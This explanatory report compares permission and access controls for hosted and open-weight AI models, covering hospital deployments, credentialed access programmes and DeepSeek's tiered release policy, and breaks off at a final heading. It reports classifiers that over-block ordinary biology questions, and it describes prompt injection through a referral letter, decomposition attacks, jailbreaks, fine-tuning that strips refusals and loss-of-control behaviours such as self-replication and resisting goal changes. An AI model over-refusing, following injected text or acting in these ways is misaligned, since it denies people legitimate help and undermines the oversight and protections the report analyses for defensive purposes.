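# Permission systems for open-weight AI models: limiting access and adjusting it as risk changes

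## What a permission is, and what changes when a model can be downloaded

An AI language model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of learned numbers that turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights and a computer large enough to hold them can run the model and change it. Some developers (the organisations that train models) offer hosted models, keeping the weights on their own servers and letting people use the model through a website or a programming interface. Others release open-weight models, publishing the weights for anyone to download, whether or not the code and training data are also public. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) likewise counts a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if a licence restricts how people may use it.

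A permission system controls who may use which of a model's abilities, and which tools and data the model may use. The developer of a hosted model can run such a system as long as it runs the servers. For an open-weight model, it is much less clear who could run the system or whom it would restrict.

A hospital might download an open-weight model, run it on its own server and connect it to two tools, one that reads patient records and one that sends email. The tools make the model an agent, which carries out tasks in several steps. Each request to use a tool is a tool call. The hospital is the operator, the party that runs this copy of the model and controls the software around it.

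The example is invented, but similar systems exist. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at University Hospital Bonn that ran the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 on a single server, first for 22 radiologists and later as an official service in a hospital with more than 10,000 employees. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on the open-weight Kimi K2.6 that has run inside the closed network of Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan since September 2026. The agent reads manuals, guidelines and files that staff upload, but its direct connection to patient records is still under construction.

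### The parts of a permission

A permission has four parts: who may act, what they may do, to which resource, and under what conditions. "The agent may read the record of a patient on the cardiology ward while a doctor from that ward is logged in" specifies all four. So does "the agent may send a message to an address inside the hospital once a doctor has approved the text." A permission's scope is the set of actions, tools, data and subjects it covers.

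*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial on shared computers by Saltzer and Schroeder, gives the standard rule for how wide the scope should be. Under its principle of least privilege, every program and every user should hold only the privileges that the job requires. The main purpose is to limit damage. If the agent summarises cardiology records and has no right to read psychiatric ones, it cannot leak psychiatric records, however badly it goes wrong. Least privilege also shortens the investigation afterwards, since fewer programs could have misused the right in question.

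Two of their other principles matter for agents. Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses any access that no rule allows. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to grant a permission, someone is soon refused and complains, but if an administrator forgets a prohibition, the access goes through and may go unnoticed. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, and updates any stored results of earlier checks when someone's authority changes. The enforcement point is the place where the system makes this check and can stop the request.

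Role-based and attribute-based access control both spare administrators from writing a separate rule for each employee and each record. David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalised role-based access control in 1992, according to *Role Based Access Control RBAC*, a project page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An administrator gives each user one or more roles, and each role carries a set of privileges. Attribute-based access control, as Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) define it, bases each decision on attributes of the person, the resource and the operation, and sometimes on conditions in the environment. Their earlier draft, *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (2013), gives the example of a hospital where any nurse practitioner in the cardiology department may view the medical records of heart patients, so a newly hired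 one needs no new rule.

Both real hospitals use rules of this kind. Staff in Bonn can log in only after passing a course on AI, which puts them in the user group that the login page checks for. In Hokkaido, only administrators and designated groups may use the tool that hands parts of a task to subagents, which are further instances of the model.

### Fixed permissions and permissions that respond to risk

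A fixed permission stays the same until an administrator edits it, while a responsive one changes when there is a risk signal, which is evidence that alters the estimated danger of granting access. Suppose the hospital's agent normally opens a few records an hour and is allowed to email colleagues freely. If it opens three hundred records in a minute, or reads an attachment from outside the hospital, the system could suspend its email until a person reviews the activity. Attribute-based rules can already do this, because a decision can change from one request to the next when an attribute's value changes, and the current risk level can be one of the attributes. Some research designs also give an agent a risk budget that its actions gradually use up.

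The Bonn system's software shuts down the containers, the sealed packages in which the model and its interface run, if a forbidden connection to the outside becomes possible. This mechanism responds to the state of the network and does not interpret what the model is doing, which makes it crude but also fairly hard to fool.

Saltzer and Schroeder consider an owner who withdraws access to a file while somebody is using it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable if the owner has just realised that the file is sensitive, but cutting the user off at once may badly disrupt the work. Tightening an agent's permissions halfway through a set of discharge letters poses the same problem. Saltzer and Schroeder judged the means of changing permissions at least as important as the means of stating them. For open-weight models, changing permissions is harder than stating them, because revocation (withdrawing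 access granted earlier) works only at an enforcement point that the revoking party still controls.

### Where a permission can be enforced

Permissions can be enforced at several points between the end of a model's training and an email leaving the hospital. The developer controls the earlier points, and the hospital controls the later ones.

| Enforcement point | What a control there can do | Who controls it once the hospital has a copy |
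|---|---|---|
| The decision to release | Keep the model hosted, widen access in stages, or publish the weights | The developer, for its next model |
| The download page | Ask for identity or acceptance of a licence; take the files down | The developer or the hosting platform, for future downloads only |
| The weights | Leave out dangerous knowledge, train the model to refuse, or lock some abilities | The hospital, which can retrain them |
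| The hardware | Run the model only on machines that meet set conditions | The hospital, unless the developer requires protected hardware |
| The software around the running model | Check log-ins, tool calls, network connections and outputs | The hospital |

Every copy of a model carries whatever the developer builds into its weights. Training data is the most promising place to start. Research by the UK AI Security Institute, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford found that removing harmful material before training can be more than ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences added afterwards, according to the Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model that lacked knowledge of biological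 threats answered questions about them effectively when given a textbook or scientific paper. An operator can therefore get around the missing knowledge by supplying such a text, without changing the weights.

Most of the hospital's own control is in the last row. In Hokkaido the server fixes which tools each version of the assistant has, so users cannot add any. The tools for hospital documents can only read them, and the sandbox where the agent runs code has no network connection. In Bonn the model's internal network has no route to the outside unless administrators allow exceptions for specific private addresses. These controls do not depend on the model behaving well, and the invented hospital would need one more of them, a mail server that accepts the agent's messages only if they go to approved addresses.

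### Protecting the operator and protecting everyone else

Suppose a referral letter contains hidden text telling the agent to email the patient's file to an outside address. This is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material an agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes. Even if the model follows the instruction, the mail server rejects the message because the address is not on the approved list. The same rule catches mistakes such as a mistyped recipient. The control protects the operator, and the patients in its care, from a mistaken or hijacked model. The hospital wants this protection, owns the machines that provide it and has no reason to switch it off.

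It can restrain its own staff in much the same way, because a doctor who wants to browse a neighbour's record does not have the administrator's password.

Holding the weights locally does not automatically provide any of this. Nowak and colleagues warn that chat histories and server logs become sensitive data in their own right, and the Bonn data protection officer required a 30-day limit on storing chats. Their automated tests confirmed that the network barriers held, and monitoring detected no outside connection during a week of use by 22 radiologists. The tests are the better evidence, since a week of ordinary work does little to test a barrier. These barriers also do not improve what the model writes, because a permission limits what an agent can do but does not correct errors in the documents it is allowed to produce. Of the 16 participants who used the model to draft conclusions from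 findings, three reported critical errors, and two of those three reported more than one.

Now suppose someone else downloads the same weights to run an email fraud. This person is also an operator and controls the server, tools and mail settings just as the hospital does. The developer could ship the model with a guardrail, a separate filter that checks inputs and outputs. The hospital would probably install it, but the fraudster would leave it out. This second kind of control has to protect other people from the operator, and almost every place where it could act belongs to the operator.

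So the same filter can achieve the first aim but not the second, and it is still worth shipping. The UK AI Security Institute concedes that anyone can trivially disable external safeguards, but finds them useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and for companies that build products on the model.

### Why the developer loses control

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder used the phrase "putting strings on information" to describe keeping control over information after its release. For example, a tax adviser who receives a client's income figures should not be able to pass them on to a firm that prepares mailing lists. Saltzer and Schroeder found that such systems were rare and their mechanisms incomplete. Developers keep almost no control over model weights once they publish them, and Casper and colleagues explain what this means for managing risk.

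When a model is hosted, its filters run on the developer's machines, between the user and the weights. Someone who runs a private copy can switch off or leave out these filters and any other safeguards that sit outside the model.

Operators can also retrain the model. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, can remove a model's refusals or add harmful abilities. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Researchers have tried to train models to resist such changes. They often report that their methods withstand thousands of examples of hostile training, but when other teams attack these defences, the best hold for only several hundred steps. Even if a defence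 survived thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to break it, though collecting suitable training data could be a bigger obstacle. Fine-tuning for harmless purposes can also weaken safeguards. For example, a hospital that retrains its model on radiology reports may unintentionally weaken the model's refusals. This is another reason to keep important checks outside the weights.

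Nobody can recall copies of a model once people have downloaded them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models. After outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. A developer can take the files down, which slows the spread but leaves existing copies working.

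Once a model can be downloaded, nobody can monitor all its copies from one place. The developer of a hosted model can ask who its customers are, check their requests for misuse and enforce its rules. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that the developer can update filters or shut the system down, and notes that it can do none of these things after an open release. A responsive permission needs a signal that risk has changed, and the developer of an open-weight model may never receive one. Methods for tracing released models exist, but they do not show how a model is being used on a private server.

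OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass refusals, and that the company could then neither add protections nor revoke access. To test this risk before release, OpenAI used its own training tools to fine-tune gpt-oss-120b for biological, chemical and cyber misuse. It concluded that even this version did not reach the level it calls "High" capability. Testing at this stage is sensible because the release decision is the one enforcement point a developer fully controls. However, the conclusion is a single judgement about techniques known in 2025, and people can keep modifying the model indefinitely.

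### What open weights make possible

The hospital relies on the same properties that trouble the developer. In Hokkaido, data derived from patients may not leave the closed network, so staff cannot use an outside provider's model to work with it. Nowak and colleagues report that hospitals in many countries forbid external language models for clinical data. These hospitals must often use an open-weight model or none. Because nobody can recall the copy, the hospital can keep one tested version for years. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026), a study of extracting information from radiology reports, lists among the advantages of local use that the model does not change without notice and that no vendor can retire it. In that study, a small open-weight model fine-tuned on hardware no larger than a consumer graphics card matched a leading hosted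 model on the task.

Downloadable weights also help outside researchers, who can retrain a model, examine its internal workings and measure how harmful a modified version could be. Users of a hosted model usually see only its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues say the release of DeepSeek-R1 enabled independent safety research on a model near the frontier. But a developer that publishes weights may still not be candid. Among ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, Casper and colleagues found that only the developer of gpt-oss reported testing its model against malicious modification. Some major developers of open-weight models also put legal or technical obstacles in the way of good-faith safety testing.

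Open weights also spread power over AI more widely. If every capable model were hosted, a handful of companies would decide who may use AI, for what purposes and at what price, and could change their minds at any time. How widely open weights spread that power depends on the size of the model. The Bonn and Hokkaido servers each hold eight data-centre graphics processors, which a university hospital can buy but most individuals cannot. Many more people can run smaller models.

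It remains uncertain how much danger open weights add beyond what people could do through hosted models. Casper and colleagues expect the answer to differ between models. Some might enable serious misuse if released openly, some might hinder science or concentrate power if kept closed, and others might be dangerous either way. A developer that publishes everything at once has to decide which kind of model it has before anyone outside has used it.

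## Hosted models: access by verified identity and content category

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers handles every request, so it can offer a capability to some customers, refuse it to others, and quickly reverse either decision. However, it usually doesn't have reliable information about who is making each request.

That gap is serious for dual-use capabilities, which serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a user asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask this, and so might someone who wants to alter a virus to evade the immune system. Both would type the same words, so a filter that reads only the text must either refuse the researcher or help the attacker. Users can explain why they are asking, but anyone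 can claim to work in a vaccine laboratory.

Attackers can exploit this with a decomposition attack. If a model refuses a plainly harmful request, they can split it into ordinary-looking questions and combine the answers. A better filter for obviously harmful text does little to stop this.

### Wybitul's proposal

Wybitul would have the provider refuse ambiguous questions by default and let users unlock them with evidence from outside the conversation.

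The provider first defines content categories, groups of sensitive topics sorted by field and risk. Existing schemes such as biosafety levels mostly classify whole organisms, so experts would have to divide the work into smaller parts (obtaining a pathogen, growing it, purifying it, running the equipment) and judge how often people use each part for harmless and harmful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lists precursors as well as finished weapons, which suggests that such a division is sometimes possible. Wybitul concedes that some harmful knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that people also need for harmless work.

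Each category then gets its own credential requirement. In Wybitul's illustration for pathogen biology, basic knowledge requires no credential, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and information about viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. An identity check deters some people and gives investigators a record, but it does not show that someone means well. A certificate is stronger evidence because some authority has judged the holder fit to handle dangerous material.

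The system has to identify which category each of the model's answers belongs to. The provider could train a separate model for each set of permissions. This is robust because a model can't reveal information it never learned, but it might mean maintaining dozens of models. The provider could also keep each sensitive subject in its own module and monitor which modules activate. The option closest to current practice is a classifier, a separate AI system that checks the output. Classifiers have to be fast, so they are sometimes less capable than the model they check, and an attacker may find wording that the model can interpret but the classifier can't.

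The system's response depends on the risk and the classifier's confidence. If confidence is high, the system refuses and names the credential that would unlock the answer. In borderline cases, the model may write the answer, but the system keeps a fuller log and runs an extra safety review before showing it to the user. Repeated violations can lead to tighter restrictions.

Suppose a virologist with a biosafety certificate on file asks about viral surface proteins. The classifier places the answer in the high-risk category, and the system finds the certificate and releases the answer. If a user without a certificate asks the same question, the system withholds the answer and requests a certificate. That user may well be a biology student, and immunology textbooks cover much of the answer.

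### What it would cost

Wybitul estimates that an identity check costs under two dollars per user, paid once, based on commercial services such as Stripe Identity. The estimate applies only to the middle category. For a researcher who has no biosafety certificate, getting one would cost far more than two dollars and take far longer than a few minutes.

Wybitul's other estimate is for a badly calibrated system that requires verification for every question about pathogens, which would affect about 0.85% of queries. Wybitul used the Anthropic Economic Index, a dataset of one million anonymised conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, grouped by topic, and added up the topics whose descriptions contained terms such as "virus", "bacteria" or "immune", after excluding some misleading ones. For comparison, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, an existing set of filters, wrongly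 refuse around 0.5% of queries.

An average over all users understates the burden on specialists. Most people would never encounter the check, while a virologist would need the credential for much of the working day. The data also exclude companies that use the model through its API, where some professional biology work probably happens.

The proposal was conceptual, and nobody had tested whether classifiers can sort answers into risk categories in this way. The estimates measure inconvenience, not how many attackers the system would stop. Wybitul's case is strongest where a provider asks for credentials only on requests it would otherwise refuse, because legitimate users then lose nothing and can get answers they would otherwise be denied.

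In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose putting less weight on content and more on the person. They argue that current tools cannot reliably tell whether a newly designed protein is dangerous, since searching for similarity to known pathogens misses new designs. They model their scheme for hosted biological design tools on banks' checks against money laundering. A university or company vouches for its researchers and may lose its own access if they misuse the tool. The provider compares what each user generates with the purpose that the user declared. Sequences resembling viral proteins are a risk signal if the user claimed to be studying mitochondria, but not if the user is developing a flu vaccine. A person must review the case before the provider suspends anyone.

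### OpenAI's trusted access for cyber defence

The systems that companies deployed in 2026 began mainly with cybersecurity, where the same skill can be used to find a flaw and fix it or to find a flaw and break in. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now part of a product suite called Daybreak and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as analysing malware and validating patches, while Daybreak Red covers vulnerability research and authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. Adults can apply for Blue as individuals, but only organisations can apply for Red. OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risk and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

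Approval makes certain models refuse less often. Stronger models tend to require a higher tier. Blue is enough for GPT-6 Sol, while GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has Red. The reduced refusals stay off until approved users turn them on, a modest application of least privilege. These users may test only systems they own or have permission to test. An identity check cannot establish ownership or permission, so this part of the system still depends heavily on what the user says.

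Risk signals can come from the account or the request. OpenAI can withdraw an individual's approval if the user disables the required login protections or no longer has a qualifying hardware key, a physical device that proves who is logging in. These requirements matter because a thief who takes over a verified account also gets its owner's permissions. If an approved user's request looks offensive or too ambiguous, the system can still block it, slow it down or send it to another model.

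When an organisation's administrator changes who has access, the change takes effect within about 10 to 15 minutes. Users can report a wrongly blocked request to Support, but Support cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI once found a fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue users affected. It apologised and told them to apply again, but did not guarantee approval.

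### Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including one that had been in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. The company gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The risk signal was the model's ability, regardless of who used it.

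Anthropic selected members of Project Glasswing largely by how much damage an attack on them could do. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements before joining. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect over 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic also expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards. If so, the restriction gave defenders a head start on patching but could not keep the capability scarce for long.

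Access was informal at first. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for it. In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into the top tier of an expanded scheme with published criteria, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target time for a decision |
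|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None; the US government takes part in the review |

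Higher tiers require more evidence. An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and supplies a recent report, contract or client reference.

The programme loosens only the cybersecurity safeguards, and the biology safeguards stay in place in every tier. This is close to Wybitul's idea of a credential that gives access to only one subject. Life science researchers apply through a separate programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

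Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An organisation that exceeds its user limit in the developer console loses the special access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days, ideally with better evidence, but Anthropic also decides the new application.

### Sending requests to a weaker model

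Users need no special credential for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Anthropic describes it as the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, with additional safeguards. At launch, classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, the use of a model's answers to train a competing one. When they flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Because Opus is also a strong model, a mistaken flag inconveniences the user less than a refusal would.

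The permission changes within a conversation depending on its content. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger a switch even when the user's words would not. The user can edit the message and try again, or turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. Users can report mistakes through a feedback button, and API customers can also use an appeal form, according to a statement quoted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. Anthropic uses the reports to narrow its classifiers, which helps later users more than the person who complained.

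Correcting a rule takes longer than applying it. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it preferred overly broad safeguards to delaying the model for weeks or months. In August, it rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Questions about symptoms and laboratory results now mostly get through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Wybitul's question about viral surface proteins could therefore still go there, whether a vaccine researcher or an attacker asked it.

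The fastest and broadest change came from the US government. On June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. It objected that the technique had revealed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that everyone lost access because the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Anthropic restored the models on July 1, after the government lifted the controls. Better identity checks would have allowed a narrower suspension, but they would also have made it easier to exclude people by nationality.

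### Surveillance, exclusion and error

An identity check can create a record of a named person's questions about viruses or software flaws. Wybitul acknowledges the danger of surveillance and leaks, and recommends clear privacy policies and tools for studying logs without exposing individuals. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required 30 days' retention of all traffic on models of this class. It argues that checking each request separately would miss some attacks that are spread across many requests. It also promises not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned that safety monitoring now comes with potential government visibility. Anthropic's promises about its own conduct do not settle what a government could demand.

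Credentials also favour people in established institutions and well-served countries. Wybitul suggests that providers work with regional authorities and approve people by hand in the meantime. Feldman and colleagues would let a university sponsor an independent researcher, but they treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of risk, which could count a newcomer's lack of connections against them. They argue that people outside institutions have little reason to use tools capable of designing a pandemic agent. This is fairly convincing for those tools but much less so for cybersecurity, where both companies admit individuals to their lower tiers. Even in cybersecurity, OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. Its biology programme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is more restrictive and admits only selected institutions that have service agreements with the company.

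Classifier errors also hinder independent evaluation. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or sent them to Opus. Even professional testers could not readily tell whether the full model or a weaker one was answering. Anthropic at first planned to limit Fable's effectiveness on requests about developing advanced AI models without telling users, which would have left them unable to contest the restriction. It made the limit visible after protests, which the software developer Simon Willison described.

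Classifiers also let some harmful requests through. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, one that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks preventing all such jailbreaks is probably impossible, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect and stop an attack before anyone uses it at scale. This defence is reasonable for a hosted model because the company holds the logs and can close the attacker's account.

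### What a download removes

If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5, anyone who ran them without the classifiers would have something close to Mythos, because the two share an underlying model and the classifiers are separate systems. There would be no account to check, so a person without a biosafety certificate would get the same answer about viral surface proteins as a virologist.

The provider would also no longer see the log. A series of harmless-looking questions that add up to a harmful one would leave a record only if the operator chose to keep one on their own disk. Feldman and colleagues accept this limit and say their scheme works only if biological tools stay hosted. They suggest that the US government use funding conditions or export controls to keep the most capable tools hosted, which they expect to slow the spread but not stop it.

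Releasing the weights would also remove the power to suspend access. An order like the one of June 12 could have stopped official downloads, but every copy already taken would have kept running, including any held by the people the government was worried about. A hospital that relied on the hosted Fable 5 lost access for nearly three weeks, but it could have kept working if it had run a downloaded model.

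## DeepSeek's release policy: three risk tiers for publishing weights

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, hosts its models on its own website and API and also publishes their weights, mostly under the permissive MIT licence. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of how it decides which models to release in each way. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), hosting a model and publishing its weights need separate approvals, so a model that DeepSeek clears for its own servers does not automatically qualify for download.

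The separation reflects how much less control the company has over a model once people have downloaded it, as 刘 (2026) points out in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. DeepSeek nevertheless says it remains committed to open weights. 程 (2026) gives the most detailed account of the policy in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* and lists the benefits the company sees in open weights, including faster research and local control of data. DeepSeek also argues that defences users can adapt themselves make society less dependent on any single closed system.

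### What DeepSeek tests

The policy covers four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Harmful manipulation includes deceiving or persuading people on a large scale. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, reports that DeepSeek's loss-of-control category includes behaviours such as self-replication, resisting changes to set goals, seeking power and building other AI systems autonomously.

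In each area, the evaluators ask, in order, what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the mitigations available in a given channel can reduce the resulting risk to an acceptable level. The second question separates a model that could deceive people from one that tends to. This matters a good deal to an honest operator, who wants to know how the model will behave if left alone, but it matters less for protecting other people from a malicious operator, who can retrain the model to change its tendencies.

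The answer to the third question can differ between a model's hosted service and its open weights, because filters and account closures protect only the hosted service. For open weights, the answer depends on whatever protection remains inside the model.

DeepSeek therefore retests every model it plans to publish, in all four areas, with the service's filters switched off. This is much closer to what a downloader receives, but the model keeps the refusals it learned in training, which fine-tuning can remove. OpenAI went further before releasing gpt-oss-120b by retraining the model for misuse and measuring the result. The detailed press accounts of DeepSeek's policy mention no such test. Without one, a model could pass because it refuses dangerous requests, then lose those refusals soon after release.

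### The three tiers

DeepSeek grades each model against both the strongest models that anyone can download at the time and the world's leading hosted models. The evaluators compare models separately in each risk area and ignore overall rankings, because a model with an unremarkable average could still be the best at one dangerous skill.

| Tier in a risk area | How the model compares | Conditions for publishing its weights |
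|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | It passes the applicable safety assessments |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted models | Red-line analysis; strict mitigation; testing without guardrails; consideration of a staged release; explicit approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading hosted models | Red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, recorded internally; approval by the ethics committee |

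A red line is a level of risk that a developer has decided not to exceed. Red-line analysis estimates how close the model comes to that level once mitigations are in place. For its red-line categories, DeepSeek refers to the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

At L2, DeepSeek must prioritize mitigations that keep working after release. Removing dangerous material from the training data might qualify, but a server filter does not. At L3, DeepSeek withholds the weights by default and may publish them only if the analysis finds a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

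DeepSeek relies on experts to make these judgements and sets no numerical limits. It does not commit to publishing its full safety-margin analyses, but each model card, the document that accompanies a release, will name the risk areas covered, summarise the test results and give the reasons for publishing. The ethics committee has at least seven members, from the company's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. The teams that evaluate models are separate from those that manage releases, but the committee that approves a release includes people whose work benefits from it. 刘 observes that it remains to be seen whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

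### One model, two grades

In this hypothetical example, DeepSeek has finished a model called Heron. The scores below are invented and range from 0 to 100, with a higher score meaning a more dangerous capability.

| Risk area | Heron | Strongest open-weight model | Leading hosted model | Heron's tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 70 | 65 | 90 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 40 | 55 | 80 | L1 |
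| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 60 | 75 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 45 | 70 | L1 |

Heron is unremarkable in three areas, but it would be the best downloadable model for cyberattacks. DeepSeek cannot release Heron's biology abilities and withhold its cybersecurity abilities, because the same weights produce both. The L2 grade therefore applies to the whole release. DeepSeek has to do a red-line analysis for cyberattacks, apply mitigations that still work after the weights are downloaded, test Heron without filters, consider releasing it in stages and get the committee's approval.

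While the committee deliberates, a rival publishes an open-weight model that scores 75 for cyberattacks. Heron's score of 70 is now below that of the strongest open model, so Heron is L1 in all four areas. DeepSeek no longer needs the red-line analysis or the committee's approval, although Heron's weights and what someone could do with them have not changed.

A new hosted model can lower a grade as well. If Heron had scored 92, it would have been L3, and DeepSeek would have had to show a safety margin. A competitor's hosted model scoring 95 would then have moved Heron down to L2. This second shift is harder to justify because people who want to misuse the competitor's model still have to get past its filters and account checks, whereas publishing Heron would give them a similar ability with no provider monitoring how they use it. The policy partly accounts for this difference by still requiring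 a red-line analysis for L2 models.

### The case for comparing models with each other

The comparison rests on marginal risk, the additional danger that a release creates beyond what people can already do. Once the rival's model is available, an attacker who wants the best free tool will download that one. Withholding Heron would barely hinder the attacker, and it would deprive researchers, companies and hospitals of a useful model. In 2024, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* based its framework for judging open releases on marginal risk. It examined what such models add to existing technology, including closed models and ordinary web search, and concluded that there was too little research at the time to tell for several kinds of misuse.

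The argument works best when the two models are close substitutes, which a capability score does not establish. If Heron runs on a single consumer graphics card while the rival's model needs a rack of servers, publishing Heron would put a slightly weaker ability within reach of far more people. Heron could also be better at a particular step of an attack despite its lower total score. A careful evaluator would compare the models' running costs and their performance on individual tasks before treating the existence of a stronger model as reassurance.

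A more basic objection is that the bar rises as open models improve. Suppose experts would put the red line for cyberattacks at 85, and the strongest open model scores 65. Four developers then release models scoring 70, 75, 80 and 85 in turn. Each developer can truthfully say it added only five points, but together they have raised the strongest open model's score from 65 to the red line.

An L1 release cannot raise the bar in this way, because by definition it is weaker than something people can already download. The bar rises when DeepSeek approves an L2 or L3 release, or when another developer publishes a stronger model. DeepSeek can use the red-line analysis to restrain its own releases, since it measures a model against a limit that does not depend on competitors, but it cannot restrain other developers this way. If a less careful developer publishes a model beyond the red line, anything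 slightly weaker becomes L1 and does not require a red-line analysis, even if it is beyond the red line too.

DeepSeek's policy partly addresses this problem. According to 程, its risk estimates must record the severity and likelihood of the harm, how uncertain the estimate is and why, and the release's marginal and cumulative contributions. In the example, the fourth developer would have to record a figure closer to 20 points than 5. An L1 model must also pass a safety assessment, and DeepSeek says it will not release any model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. These provisions would allow the company to hold back an L1 model. But the reported details of the policy don't include how large a cumulative contribution would have to be before DeepSeek stopped, so the committee would see the problem in the record but would not be obliged to act on it.

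People who accept the marginal-risk argument can reply that a fixed limit would achieve little if others ignored it, because DeepSeek would lose users to the rival and attackers would have the rival's model anyway. This is true of a single decision, but if every developer reasons this way, the least cautious one sets the standard for all of them. The value of DeepSeek's restraint therefore depends partly on whether it makes other developers more cautious, which we can't learn by comparing test scores.

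### Concordia AI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

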